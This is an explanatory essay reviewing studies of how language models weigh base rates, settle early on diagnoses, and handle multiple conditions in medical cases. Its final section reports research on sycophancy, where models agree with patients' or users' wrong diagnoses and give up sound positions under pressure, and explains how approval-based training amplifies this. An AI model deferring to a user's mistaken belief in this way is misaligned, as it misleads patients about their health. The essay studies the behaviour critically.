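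The first case was a 35-year-old smoker with a fever, a productive cough and worsening breathlessness, and the test was a chest X-ray for possible pneumonia. The second was a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms and no particular risk of breast cancer, who was due for a mammogram. The third was a 43-year-old woman with a normal ECG and chest pain that was not typical of heart disease. Her test was an exercise stress test, which checks for signs that too little blood reaches the heart muscle during effort (cardiac ischaemia). The fourth was a 65-year-old man who was seeing his doctor about arthritis and mentioned that his urine smelled, but had no pain or difficulty passing it. His test was a urine culture, which checks for bacteria.

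Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, gave GPT-4 each of the same cases a hundred times in October 2023. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, repeated the test with o1-preview, one of the first models that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. The table gives the median answers, in percent.

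| Case and stage | Reference | Clinicians | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before X-ray | 25–42 | 80 | 72 | 70 |
| after a positive X-ray | 46–65 | 95 | 95 | 94.9 |
| after a negative X-ray | 10–19 | 50 | 25 | 28.5 |
| Breast cancer, before mammogram | 0.2–0.3 | 5 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| after a positive mammogram | 3–9 | 50 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| after a negative mammogram | under 0.05 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
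| Cardiac ischaemia, before stress test | 1–4.4 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| after a positive stress test | 2–11 | 70 | 69 | 10.9 |
| after a negative stress test | 0.4–2.5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Urinary infection, before culture | 0–1 | 20 | 26 | 15 |
| after a positive culture | 0–8.3 | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| after a negative culture | 0–0.1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The clinicians' medians were too high at every stage of every case. Morgan and colleagues attribute this mostly to the starting probabilities. They divided each person's post-test odds by the pretest odds to get the likelihood ratio that the person had implicitly applied. For the urine culture the median ratio was 9, which matches the research, so the clinicians who ended up at 80% had adjusted reasonably from a starting estimate that was too high. For a positive stress test, both the starting estimate and the adjustment were too high. The median ratio was 21,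 when the evidence supports a ratio between 2 and 2.7. These estimates had consequences for treatment, since 78% said they would treat the woman with chest pain for ischaemia after a positive result. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports similar overestimates from 414 doctors in Istanbul.

The survey also included a question that described no patient and was nearly identical to one that Casscells and colleagues asked in 1978. Respondents estimated the chance that someone with a positive test had the disease, given a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 and a false positive rate of 5%. The clinicians' median answer was 95%. GPT-4 almost always gave the correct answer, 2%.

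GPT-4 could have remembered the answer, which textbooks and websites have explained for decades, so its success where the clinicians failed doesn't prove that it had mastered the problem. It may also have relied on memory in the breast cancer case. Its median answer after a positive mammogram was 7.8%, which is also the answer to Eddy's classic mammogram problem. That problem starts from a prevalence of 1%, close to GPT-4's 1.4% and several times the true figure for this woman. Moving from 1.4% to 7.8% implies a likelihood ratio of about 6, but the evidence supports at least 13. The answer was within the reference range because GPT-4 started too high and then adjusted too little.

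In the stress test example, by contrast, GPT-4 put the woman's chance of ischaemia at 3% before the test, well within the reference range. After a positive result, its estimate rose to 69%, which would take a likelihood ratio of more than 70, although this calculation is rough because the figures are medians. With the ratio that the research supports, the estimate would have risen from 3% to only about 6% to 8%. GPT-4 could state the right base rate, and it could combine a base rate with a test result in the example with explicit numbers, but it did not combine them correctly when given a patient.

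By this measure, o1-preview no longer had the problem. Its estimate rose from 5% to 10.9%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 2.3, in the middle of the range the evidence supports. But it did no better than GPT-4 on pneumonia, where both models started at about 70% for a woman whose true chance was at most 42%. The clinicians made the same mistake, starting at 80%. Fever, cough and breathlessness are textbook symptoms of pneumonia, but they also occur with bronchitis and other common chest infections. Of all the answers in the experiment, the pneumonia estimates come closest to plain base-rate neglect.

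The urine case needs a different explanation. Older people often have harmless bacteria in their urine, and they need no antibiotics unless they have symptoms of an infection. A positive culture in a patient without symptoms shows only that bacteria are present, so the reference probability stays at or below 8.3%. Both models gave an estimate of 90%. The wording presented the case as a possible urinary tract infection, and Rodman and colleagues think this led GPT-4 to treat it as one. Some clinicians did not accept the label. The middle half of their estimates ran from 30% to 95%, compared with 90% to 95% for GPT-4. A better prevalence figure would not have helped a model that mistook harmless bacteria for an infection.

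GPT-4's consistency also makes its overall result look better than it was. Rodman and colleagues report that its average error was smaller than the clinicians' in every case, both before testing and after a negative result. But in the urine case, before the culture, GPT-4's median of 26% was further from the truth than the clinicians' 20%. Its average error was still smaller because some clinicians gave very high answers, while the hundred GPT-4 runs, which are more like one repeated opinion than a hundred separate ones, all stayed near 26%.

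These models date from 2023 and 2024, and four cases from one published survey are weak evidence about their successors. The change on the stress test case suggests that models that reason before answering may handle test results better. The urine case suggests that more reasoning doesn't help when a model starts from the wrong idea of what the test detects.

### Whether a stated probability guides the advice

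A sensible probability from a model helps a patient only if the model's advice follows from it. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this link in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, using several families of models and simplified diagnosis tasks from four areas of medicine. They asked a model for the probability that a patient had a condition. They then asked it to choose an action for the same patient in a separate conversation, so that the first answer could not influence the second.

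Yamin and colleagues then tested whether the models' recommendations contained information missing from their stated probabilities. Suppose a model gives each of two hundred patients a 30% probability of having a disease and recommends treatment for half of them. If that figure reflects all the information the model has about the disease, the patients it recommends for treatment should be no more likely to have the disease than the others. If they have the disease more often, the model's recommendations reflect information about the patients that its stated probability left out. They found such a difference, though it was small for the strongest models.

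This is somewhat reassuring about recent models, because it means researchers can learn something about a strong model's decisions by asking it for probabilities. That was not true of the models that Gao and colleagues tested. But a model could pass this test while neglecting prevalence, as long as it did so in both conversations. If it gives a 70% probability for a disease when the true probability is 8%, and then recommends treatment, it passes because its recommendation matches its estimate.

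*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) uses a design that could catch this, although its task is not medical. A man and a woman work at the same hospital, and one is a doctor and the other a nurse. The model first estimates the chance that the man is the doctor. It is then told that one of the two recently performed surgery, and it estimates again. Finally, it estimates what percentage of doctors and of nurses of that person's sex perform surgery. A researcher can use the first and last answers to calculate what the second should have been. Asking a current model the same three questions about a patient, a disease and a test result would show whether it still makes the mistake GPT-4 made with the stress test.

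### Missing rare diseases

A model can also give prevalence too much weight. If a young woman had a breast lump, such a model would keep naming a common, harmless cause even after an examination and a scan had pointed strongly to cancer.

In *MOBAYES*, Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues (2026) argue that unaided language models neglect how common a disease is. They present a system in which a separate program calculates the probabilities, and compare it with models working alone. In one experiment, GPT-5.4 interviewed 50 simulated patients from a dataset with 49 diseases, then named a diagnosis or declined to. Kesmen and colleagues divided the diseases into common, medium and rare, and write that the unaided model "degrades sharply on rare diseases".

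Their figures from this experiment hardly support that. GPT-5.4's first choice was right for 11 of the 20 patients with common diseases (55%), 12 of the 17 with diseases of medium prevalence (71%) and 7 of the 13 with rare ones (54%). It was about as accurate for rare diseases as for common ones. When it committed to a diagnosis, it was right 60% of the time for common diseases and 50% for rare ones, but there were too few patients to establish a difference of that size.

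A second experiment gave clearer results, with all four models scoring lower on rare diseases than on common ones. GPT-5.4 listed how often patients with each of 18 diseases have each symptom, and the team generated simulated patients from those figures. The score, from 0 to 100, combines how often the unaided model's diagnoses were right with how often it gave one. GPT-5.4 scored 95 on common diseases and 75 on rare ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested on patients generated in the same way from a Gemini model's figures, scored 88 and 79. The smaller models from the two companies also did worse on rare diseases, and GPT-5.4-nano fell from 70 to 29. However, each company's two models were tested on only 50 patients, and the models themselves had estimated which diseases were rare.

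Kesmen and colleagues blame the training text, in which common diseases appear more often. This is plausible, but their experiments do not test it. That would require counting diseases in the training text, as Jia and colleagues did for OLMo, but OpenAI and Google do not publish their training text. Knowing the models' wrong answers would help too, since a model biased towards common diseases should name them in place of rare ones. A low score on rare diseases could also mean that the model knows less about them, or that their symptoms are harder to tell apart.

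The mix of patients also matters. In the first experiment, the rarest third of the diseases accounted for 13 of the 50 patients, and in the second, every disease had at least one patient. Rare diseases would be much less frequent in an emergency department. Suppose one disease is fifty times as common as another, but a patient's findings are ten times as probable with the rare disease. The common disease is still five times as likely, so a doctor who names it will be right about five such patients in six. If a test includes equal numbers of patients with these findings from each disease, the same doctor will be wrong half the time. She will seem biased towards common diseases, though she has weighed the evidence correctly for the patients she normally sees.

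Kesmen and colleagues found this trade-off in their own program. When it started from the true frequencies of the diseases in the dataset, it diagnosed 62% of the patients with rare diseases correctly. When it started from equal probabilities, that rose to 77%, but accuracy on the medium group fell from 76% to 65%. Overall accuracy was 70% either way. The numbers are again small, and each change amounts to only two patients. Kesmen and colleagues add that the starting probabilities mattered little overall because the program asked at least twelve questions before it settled on a diagnosis. A chatbot that answers after a single message has much less evidence, so a bad starting probability will harm its advice more.

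A model that weighs prevalence correctly will miss some rare diseases on its first guess. This is acceptable if its answer still includes the dangerous ones and what would make them more likely. But the model is wrong to put a common disease first when the findings favour a rare one strongly enough to outweigh its rarity.

### Telling a model where the patient is

The simplest way to correct a wrong starting probability would be to put better information in the prompt. Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, in *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance*. They gave the model the patient's history and the written captions of the scans for 322 quiz cases from the journal *Radiology*, and asked it to name the most likely diagnosis and two alternatives.

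When the prompt did not state where the cases came from, the model's three diagnoses included the right one in 64.9% of cases. This rose to 70.2% when the prompt described the cases as quiz cases, in which rare diseases and odd forms of common ones are more likely than usual. It fell to 59.9% when the prompt described the model as a primary care physician and the patient as having come to its clinic. Both differences were statistically significant, but for the first diagnosis alone, the improvement with the quiz prompt, from 57.8% to 60.2%, could have been chance.

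One quiz patient had a glomus tumour of the breast, which is very rare. Claude ranked this diagnosis first when the prompt gave no context. When the prompt said the case came from a quiz, Claude ranked it second, behind angiolipoma, a benign tumour of fat and blood vessels. When the prompt set the case in a primary care clinic, Claude again ranked angiolipoma first and left the glomus tumour off its list.

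Fukushima and colleagues describe the lower score as a loss of performance caused by false information. But a model that allows for the setting should also score lower on these cases. A family doctor who hears about a small lump should think of common tumours first, and that answer was wrong only because the case came from a quiz. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that describing a setting can move a model's diagnoses in the right direction. It doesn't show that they move by the right amount, because the prompts contained no prevalences and Claude gave no probabilities. The quiz prompt also specified what sort of disease to look for, which is more help than a patient or a clinic could normally give. And since the cases had all been published with their answers, Claude may have seen some of them in training, and a reminder that the case came from a quiz might have helped it recall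 the answer.

Fukushima and colleagues suggest giving models local prevalence figures from regional or hospital databases. A researcher could test this with the man from the first section, whose typical history of chest pain implied a probability of about 38% in Lund and up to 89% in Dar es Salaam. The researcher would ask a model for the probability in three separate conversations: one with no location, one with the name of the hospital, and one with the local prevalence. If the estimate rises only when the prompt includes the prevalence, the model can use a base rate but doesn't supply the right one by itself. If the estimate rises only from 38% to 45%, the model has used the prevalence but given it far too little weight.

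## How early models settle on a diagnosis as evidence arrives

A patient in a chat rarely gives all the facts at once. The man at home might mention the pressure in his chest first, the furniture two messages later and his left arm only at the end. If the model names muscle strain after the first message, the information about his arm can help him only if the model changes its answer.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested fifteen models on non-medical tasks revealed in pieces. The team took problems that models usually solve, such as writing a short program or calculating how long a child needs to make sixty snowballs, and split each into single facts. Another model played the user and revealed at most one fact per turn (one message and its reply). Average performance fell from 90% when models received the whole problem at once to 65%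 when they received it in pieces, even though the simulation accepted a correct answer at any turn.

Most of the loss was in reliability. A model's best attempts at a problem were nearly as good as before, but its worst attempts were much worse. Laban and colleagues found that models filled in missing details with assumptions, proposed a full solution too soon, and then relied on it too heavily when more facts arrived. In a doctor, this would count as premature closure followed by anchoring.

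Some models avoid most of this loss. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) tested models that look up documents before answering, and at least one kept nearly all of its accuracy over several turns. In medicine, *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on real patients' questions and follow-ups, and GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. This is weaker evidence than Laban's, because a follow-up is a different question and may be harder.

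### Asking the question first or last

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, applied the same idea to diagnosis. Their test, called MINT, has 1,035 multiple-choice cases from five existing collections, including 600 cases from MedQA, a set of exam questions. A language model split each case into pieces that each hold one kind of information, such as age and sex, the main complaint, the physical examination or the laboratory results. The man in Lund would first be described as a 58-year-old, then as a 58-year-old with chest pain, and his clean ECG and normal troponin would appear only some turns later. The average case took about nine turns.

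Cutting and rewording a case could lose information. To check for this, the team rejoined the pieces and gave them to the models in a single message. Accuracy averaged only 0.76 points lower than with the original text, so any larger loss of accuracy must come from the conversation itself.

Each model then went through every case in two versions. In the question-first version, it saw the question and the possible answers before any facts about the patient, with an instruction to wait until it had enough information. After each new piece of information, it could wait, answer, or change its answer. In the question-last version, the same information came in the same order, but the question appeared only at the end, so the model could answer only once. Since nothing else differed, comparing the first answer in the question-first version with the only answer in the question-last version isolates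 the effect of answering early.

Across eleven models, accuracy was about 20 points higher when the question came last than when it came first. In the question-first version, more than 55% of answers came within the first two turns. That figure may describe only GPT-5-mini, a small commercial model, because Fang and colleagues give it alongside a chart for that model. The timing differed between models. In cases split into nine turns, the average first answer came at turn 1.0 for Med42-70B, a model tuned for medicine, at turn 3.7 for GPT-5-mini and at turn 6.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

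Most early answers were correct. Of those given in the first two turns, 18.5% were wrong. Fang and colleagues take this as a sign that errors cluster early, but GPT-5-mini's first answers in the nine-turn cases were wrong about 20% of the time regardless of the turn in which it gave them. Early answers may have been mostly correct partly because the models could see the answer options from the start. Choosing among four or five named diseases after reading "58-year-old man, chest pain" is much easier than having to think of the diseases.

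### What an early answer costs

The table shows results for six of the models on the MedQA cases, in percent. The accuracy columns must count only the cases the model answered, because MedGemma-27B has an accuracy of 76.4% but left half of the cases unanswered.

| Model | All facts in one message | Question first: first answer | Question first: final answer | Question first: never answered | Question last |
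|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1 | 87.7 | 93.2 | 21.7 | 91.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5 | 76.5 | 94.8 | 0.8 | 95.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.0 | 61.4 | 88.8 | 0.2 | 86.0 |
| MedGemma-27B | 78.3 | 73.1 | 76.4 | 50.3 | 75.6 |
| Med42-70B | 86.3 | 38.5 | 68.3 | 0.0 | 79.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.3 | 36.2 | 29.8 | 27.2 | 50.2 |

GPT-5-mini's first answers were right 76.5% of the time and its final answers 94.8%. It changed a wrong answer to a right one in 20.0% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 1.7%. Its final accuracy matched its accuracy when the question came last, so answering early made practically no difference by the end of the conversation.

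Med42-70B started much lower and did not catch up. In 99.9% of cases it answered as soon as it saw the question, before it had any facts about the patient, although the prompt told it to wait. Those first answers were guesses from the wording of the question and the options. It then corrected many of them and reached 68.3% accuracy, against 79.0% when the question came last and 86.3% when all the facts came in one message. About 7 points of the 18-point shortfall come from receiving the case in pieces, and the other 11 from answering before seeing the facts. Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, got worse as it received more facts, because it abandoned right answers more often (16.0% of cases) than it corrected wrong ones (9.6%).

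GPT-5-mini answered too soon but still revised its diagnosis later, so "premature closure" better describes Med42-70B and the small models. MINT also makes revision unusually easy. At every turn, the prompt lists "change" as one of three permitted actions, and changing a diagnosis only requires choosing another letter. The models in Laban's experiment had no such reminder and often had to rewrite a program, which may be why they recovered less. Ordinary chats also lack this reminder.

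A model's revisions also have to be based on evidence, but *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) found that models will give up a sound position when a user keeps proposing wrong diagnoses.

Early commitment thus does most harm when a model can't revise its answer or the conversation ends before it can. Most of the patient conversations described in the first section ended after one reply, so those patients would have got GPT-5-mini's first answer rather than its last. Their risk is probably smaller than the 18-point difference suggests, because a patient's opening message tends to contain more information than one of MINT's pieces. But the message may also leave out the decisive fact, which MINT's cases include.

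Models that wait can also fail to answer at all, as the "never answered" column shows. Claude Sonnet 4.6 waited longer than most, and its first answers were the most accurate of all, but in 21.7% of the cases it had still not answered after the last piece of evidence. If those count as failures, it got 73% of all cases right in the question-first version and 89% when the question came last. The evidence was the same in both versions, so the instruction to wait seems to have kept the model from answering even after the case was complete. For MedGemma-27B, the same calculation gives 38% and 75%.

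This also weakens the report's claim that models that wait longer before diagnosing lose less accuracy. A model that doesn't answer the hard cases will look accurate on the rest. Any attempt to train models to wait has to count the cases they leave unanswered.

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) distinguishes two explanations for why a model answers without evidence. The model may be too confident in its diagnosis, or it may have low confidence and answer anyway because its training favours giving users a reply. Med42-70B's behaviour looks like the second, since there was no patient yet for it to be confident about. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) define premature closure in models as any answer given when it would be safer to ask, abstain or refer, which covers both explanations.

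### Laboratory results as a trigger

Fang and colleagues also tested whether some facts make models answer sooner than other facts do. They took the 249 MedQA cases with laboratory results, spread each over ten turns, and moved the results to turn 2, turn 5 or turn 10 while keeping the rest of the case in order.

When the results came at turn 2, GPT-5-mini gave its first answer in that same turn in 75.0% of cases. The share was 88.0% for diseases that doctors diagnose mainly from laboratory tests, such as infections and blood disorders, and 45.5% for others, such as skin and nerve diseases. When the results came later, only 13.9% of first answers (turn 5) and 8.3% (turn 10) came in the same turn as the results.

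The contrast between 75% and 8% overstates the effect, because GPT-5-mini had usually answered before turn 10, leaving few cases in which laboratory results could trigger an answer. A fairer test would take only the cases still open at a given turn and compare how often the model answers when the next piece of evidence is a laboratory result and when it is not. Still, 75% at turn 2 is far more than one would expect from a model whose average first answer comes later, and the difference between the two groups of diseases also suggests that laboratory results trigger answers.

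Answering at that point can be right, since a blood culture that grows bacteria may settle the case. A normal first troponin is more dangerous because it looks just as decisive but, as in Lund, doesn't rule out an acute coronary syndrome. If laboratory results led models to wrong diagnoses, first answers should be less accurate when the results come early.

First answers were not consistently less accurate when laboratory results came early. GPT-5-mini's were right 76.8% of the time with early results, 77.6% with results in the middle and 77.1% with late ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 71.5%, 75.6% and 69.1%, so it did worst when the results came last. Yet the paper's summary recommends holding such evidence back to prevent a drop in accuracy "of up to 23.3%". That number appears to be the difference between Claude's final answer in the question-last version (92.4%) and its first answer in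 the question-first version (69.1%). The laboratory results came late in both, so the difference reflects the position of the question and not theirs. The experiment supports the claim that such results change when a model answers, but it gives little support to the claim that they make its answers worse.

### Lists that are too short and lists that are too long

In MINT, the model gives one diagnosis. A model could also settle too early by leaving diseases off its differential diagnosis. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* that models do this, and write that doctors preserve uncertainty while models "collapse prematurely onto single answers".

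The study tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference. Each case unfolds in stages, with questions about the differential diagnosis, the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment. Many questions require selecting every option that applies. Medical students matched each model's reply to the options and compared it with the official answer key. Failure rates were highest on the differential diagnosis, often above 80%, and lowest on the final diagnosis.

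A model fails a question here unless it includes every correct option and no incorrect one. Suppose a question has ten options and a model judges each of them correctly 85% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it gets all ten right in 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, of cases and fails the other 80%. The headline figure is therefore compatible with a model that is right about most diseases on most lists. The paper's averages suggest something like this, since overall accuracy, which seems to give partial credit, ranged from 81% to 90%.

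The failure rate also doesn't show whether models left out correct diagnoses or added incorrect ones. Suppose the key for the man with chest pain lists acute coronary syndrome, pulmonary embolism and aortic dissection. A model that ticks only acute coronary syndrome fails because it settled too early. A model that ticks all three and adds an inflamed heart lining also fails, but for keeping one possibility too many, which is close to the opposite fault. To support their conclusion, Rao and colleagues would need to count the correct options that models left out and the incorrect ones they added.

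No doctors took the test, so no data support the comparison with doctors. The team acknowledges that the study's design can't show how models compare with people. The team also left optional reasoning modes off, so the results provide little evidence of how the newer models perform when they work through a case before replying. A final diagnosis is easier than a differential for anyone, because the patient's test results are available by then.

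An experiment at a Boston hospital also tested doctors. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave the records of 76 emergency patients to two experienced specialists in internal medicine and to o1, the finished model that followed o1-preview. They report the results in *Performance of a large language model*, the version of their study that *Science* published. The model and each specialist listed up to five possible diagnoses at three stages: when a nurse first assessed the patient (triage), after the emergency doctor's examination, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Two other doctors scored the lists without knowing who had written them. The table gives the share of patients whose list contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

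| Stage | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

Brodeur and colleagues write that o1's lead was widest at triage, when least was known, but this is true only of its lead over the first of two physicians. That lead was 12 percentage points at triage, 11 after the examination and 3 on admission. The lead over the second physician was 17, 20 and 12 points at the same stages. At triage, o1 led the first physician by 9 patients and the second by 13. The differences were statistically significant at triage and after the examination but not at admission.

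At triage, o1 was more accurate than both doctors. This is evidence against the idea that models settle on one answer early while doctors keep their options open, because o1 would then have compared least favorably with the doctors at triage. The doctors also improved more between triage and admission, by 24 and 20 points, compared with 14 for o1. A large gap between early and late accuracy therefore doesn't indicate a fault specific to models.

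The scoring helps explain why the two studies seem to disagree. Rao's team failed a list for a single wrong entry, whereas Brodeur's gave full marks to a list with one right diagnosis and four wrong ones. Brodeur's prompt also asked for a list, so o1 could hardly settle on one disease. The experiment shows that a model can produce a useful differential from little information, but it did not test whether the model would keep considering several diagnoses in a chat where nobody had asked for five.

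In the same paper, o1-preview listed the exact diagnosis among its candidates in 78.3% of 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but ranked it first in only 52%. Replies that gave only the top candidate would have left out about a third of the correct diagnoses on those lists. On 18 teaching cases, the model's first list typically included 92% of the diseases too dangerous to miss, which was not significantly more than doctors or GPT-4 included.

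The Boston figures have several limitations. According to the earlier version of the study by Brodeur and colleagues, the triage record included a presumptive diagnosis as well as the nurse's note and vital signs. Some of the skill measured at this stage, for both o1 and the doctors, was therefore in judging whether to trust someone else's first impression. All the patients were ill enough to be admitted, so the study couldn't measure the risk of alarming people with minor problems such as pulled muscles. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, adds that the task was to write a second opinion from text, not to make decisions in real time. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objects that the paper doesn't analyse which patients the model got wrong.

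### Patients with several diseases at once

A patient may have both pneumonia and anaemia. A doctor who finds only the pneumonia has made a correct diagnosis but stopped looking too early, an error radiologists call satisfaction of search.

*CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models on simulated patients with one to four conditions. The team, which overlaps with the one behind MOBAYES, built the patients from a decision guide for treating sick children and a large set of artificial patient records. Each patient also had one or two complaints unrelated to any of the conditions. The model was given a few initial findings and could ask up to twenty questions before listing all its diagnoses, and the prompt instructed it not to stop at one.

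No model named exactly the right set of conditions in more than 10% of these consultations. On the artificial records, GPT-5.6 did so for 27% of patients with one condition, 6% of those with two and none of those with three or four. The models named more conditions when patients had more, but few of the extra ones were right, and the consultations hardly got longer.

Satisfaction of search would explain this, so the team tested it. They made GPT-5.6 keep asking questions after it would have stopped, and checked its candidate diagnoses after each one. After twenty questions, it had found an average of 1.3 conditions when there were two, 1.4 when there were three and 1.9 when there were four. The additional questions mostly produced wrong diagnoses. Telling models how many conditions to look for did not solve the problem either.

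With every finding in the prompt from the start, GPT-5.6 named the exact set of diseases for 11% of the patients built from artificial records, compared with 8% when it had to ask. The records contained enough information to identify most of the sets, since a simple statistical classifier recovered between 79% and 99% of them, though it had the advantage of learning from data of the same kind. Stopping early therefore explains at most a small part of these models' errors. Even with all the findings, they fail to infer that a second disease is present, or they add diseases the patient does not have.

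As in Rao's study, scoring only perfect answers hides some of what the models got right. Kesmen and colleagues therefore also divided the number of correct diagnoses by the number of different diseases on either the model's list or the true one. If a patient has pneumonia and anaemia and the model says pneumonia and asthma, the score is one out of three, or 0.33. By this measure, GPT-5.6 rose from 0.29 when it had to ask for information to 0.46 when it had the full record. Having to gather the evidence therefore made a difference, though completely correct answers remained rare. The score also shows the opposite error from closure. When patients had a single condition, models often found it but then wrongly added others.

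The best evidence of anchoring comes from a smaller experiment. Kesmen and colleagues created patients with two equally serious conditions and ran each consultation twice, opening with findings from a different condition each time, much like the test proposed earlier for the man who moved furniture. GPT-5.6 found the condition whose findings came first about twice as often as the other. Each condition came first in one of the two runs, so the difference can't come from one being easier to recognise.

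Anchoring may not be the only cause, though. The model was given the opening findings but had to ask for the rest, so it could miss the second condition by never asking about it. When the team replaced two opening symptoms specific to the first condition with two that both conditions cause, GPT-5.6 found the second condition in 51% of cases, up from 37%. It named both conditions in 32% of cases, up from 27%, so its diagnosis was still incomplete most of the time.

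## How suggestions from patients and doctors sway a model

The man with chest pain offers a diagnosis along with his symptoms when he says that he has probably pulled a muscle. His guess, like his age, becomes part of the language model's context, the text that it continues. The guess makes "muscle strain" a more likely continuation even if his symptoms suggest a different cause.

A patient's guess is evidence, so it should shift the model's estimate somewhat. Suppose his symptoms alone give a strain a probability of 25%, and people with strains are three times as likely to suggest a strain as people whose pain has another cause. His guess then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and should raise the probability to 50%. A model that goes to 90% has treated the ratio as 27. If he repeats the guess, the probability should not change again. A cardiologist's guess should get a higher ratio than the patient's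 because cardiologists are right more often.

Sycophancy is excessive agreement with a user. To separate it from giving an opinion proper weight, *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) asks a model for a probability three times: with no opinion in the prompt, with the opinion of an unnamed third person, and with the same opinion from the user. If the user's opinion shifts the probability further than the third person's does, the extra shift counts as sycophancy. The paper reports such shifts in forecasts of conversations and in moral and cultural judgements. The comparison would need adjusting in medicine, because a patient has information that a stranger lacks, such as whether the pain feels like last year's strain.

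### Where the extra weight comes from

The usual explanation for why suggestions sway models is that they are trained on human approval. People pick which of two replies they prefer, a second program learns to predict their choices and gives each reply a score called the reward, and developers train the model to write replies with high rewards. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred, though people also tended to prefer truthful replies.

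Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such training increases agreement with false beliefs. In an idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is its reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. In the simplest case, all replies that agree with the false belief earn one reward and all replies that correct it earn another, so that

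odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β × (reward for agreeing − reward for correcting))

If the model agreed 20% of the time before training and the last factor is 2, the odds of agreement rise from 0.25 to 0.5, which means it agrees 33% of the time after training. A model that never agreed before training would still never agree, because multiplying odds of zero leaves them at zero.

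Agreeable replies may earn only slightly more reward. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three sets of human choices between replies. People chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and much of this preference concerned claims on which the user was right. Training for a friendly tone can add to the problem. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to write more warmly, and the models' error rate on medical exam questions rose by 8.6 percentage points. Across four kinds of question, the gap in error rate between the warm and original models widened when the user stated a wrong belief. Training three of the models on curt replies caused no such general loss of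 accuracy.

Approval-seeking can't fully explain why models agree with users, because models also follow claims from other sources. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four recent models general-knowledge questions along with a wrong answer and varied who endorsed it. An apparent expert or reference work swayed the models most, followed by the user and then a neutral third party. Telling the models that the answer would be seen only by a private grader, rather than by the user, made little difference. Much of the agreement therefore seems to come from models treating an endorsement as stronger evidence than it is.

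### Patients who are sure of the wrong disease

Early tests added a single sentence to an exam question. *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models* (Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested seven such sentences, each naming a wrong answer, on 1,273 questions. In one, the patient was convinced of the answer; in another, most colleagues believed it. GPT-4 got 72.7% of the original questions right. Its score fell by 14.0 points with the sentence about colleagues, but by only 0.2 points when it was told that it had previously been confident of the wrong answer. Some of the sentences are legitimate evidence. For example, "Most frequently, doctors diagnose this as" a given disease describes base rates, and a model would also be wrong to ignore it entirely.

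*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to simulate the patient in 1,273 exam cases. The model being tested talked to the patient for three rounds before choosing one of four answers. In one version, the patient described the case neutrally. In the other, the patient believed a wrong answer and stressed the facts that supported it, but didn't leave out the facts against it.

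The study measures how much a model's accuracy declines with biased patients and what share of its errors match the patients' beliefs. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 consultations with neutral patients and in 60 of 100 with biased ones. Its accuracy declines by 20 percentage points. If 24 of its 40 wrong answers to biased patients are the ones the patients believed, 60% of its errors match the patients' beliefs. A model that chose at random among the three wrong answers would match them a third of the time.

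All six models, which are now old, lost accuracy. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 72.8% to 65.8%, and 47% of its errors matched the patient's belief. GPT-3.5 fell from 64.0% to 25.0%, and 81% of its errors matched the patient's belief. GPT-3.5 therefore gave the patient's wrong answer in about 61 of every 100 consultations, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in about 16.

But one third is too low a benchmark, because the team had the patient believe the wrong answer that GPT-4o-mini rated most misleading. A model would probably choose that answer more often than the other wrong ones even if no patient believed it. A fairer benchmark would be the share of errors that fell on the same answer with neutral patients, which the study does not report. The drop in accuracy doesn't depend on this benchmark, but it combines the effects of the stated belief and the slanted story.

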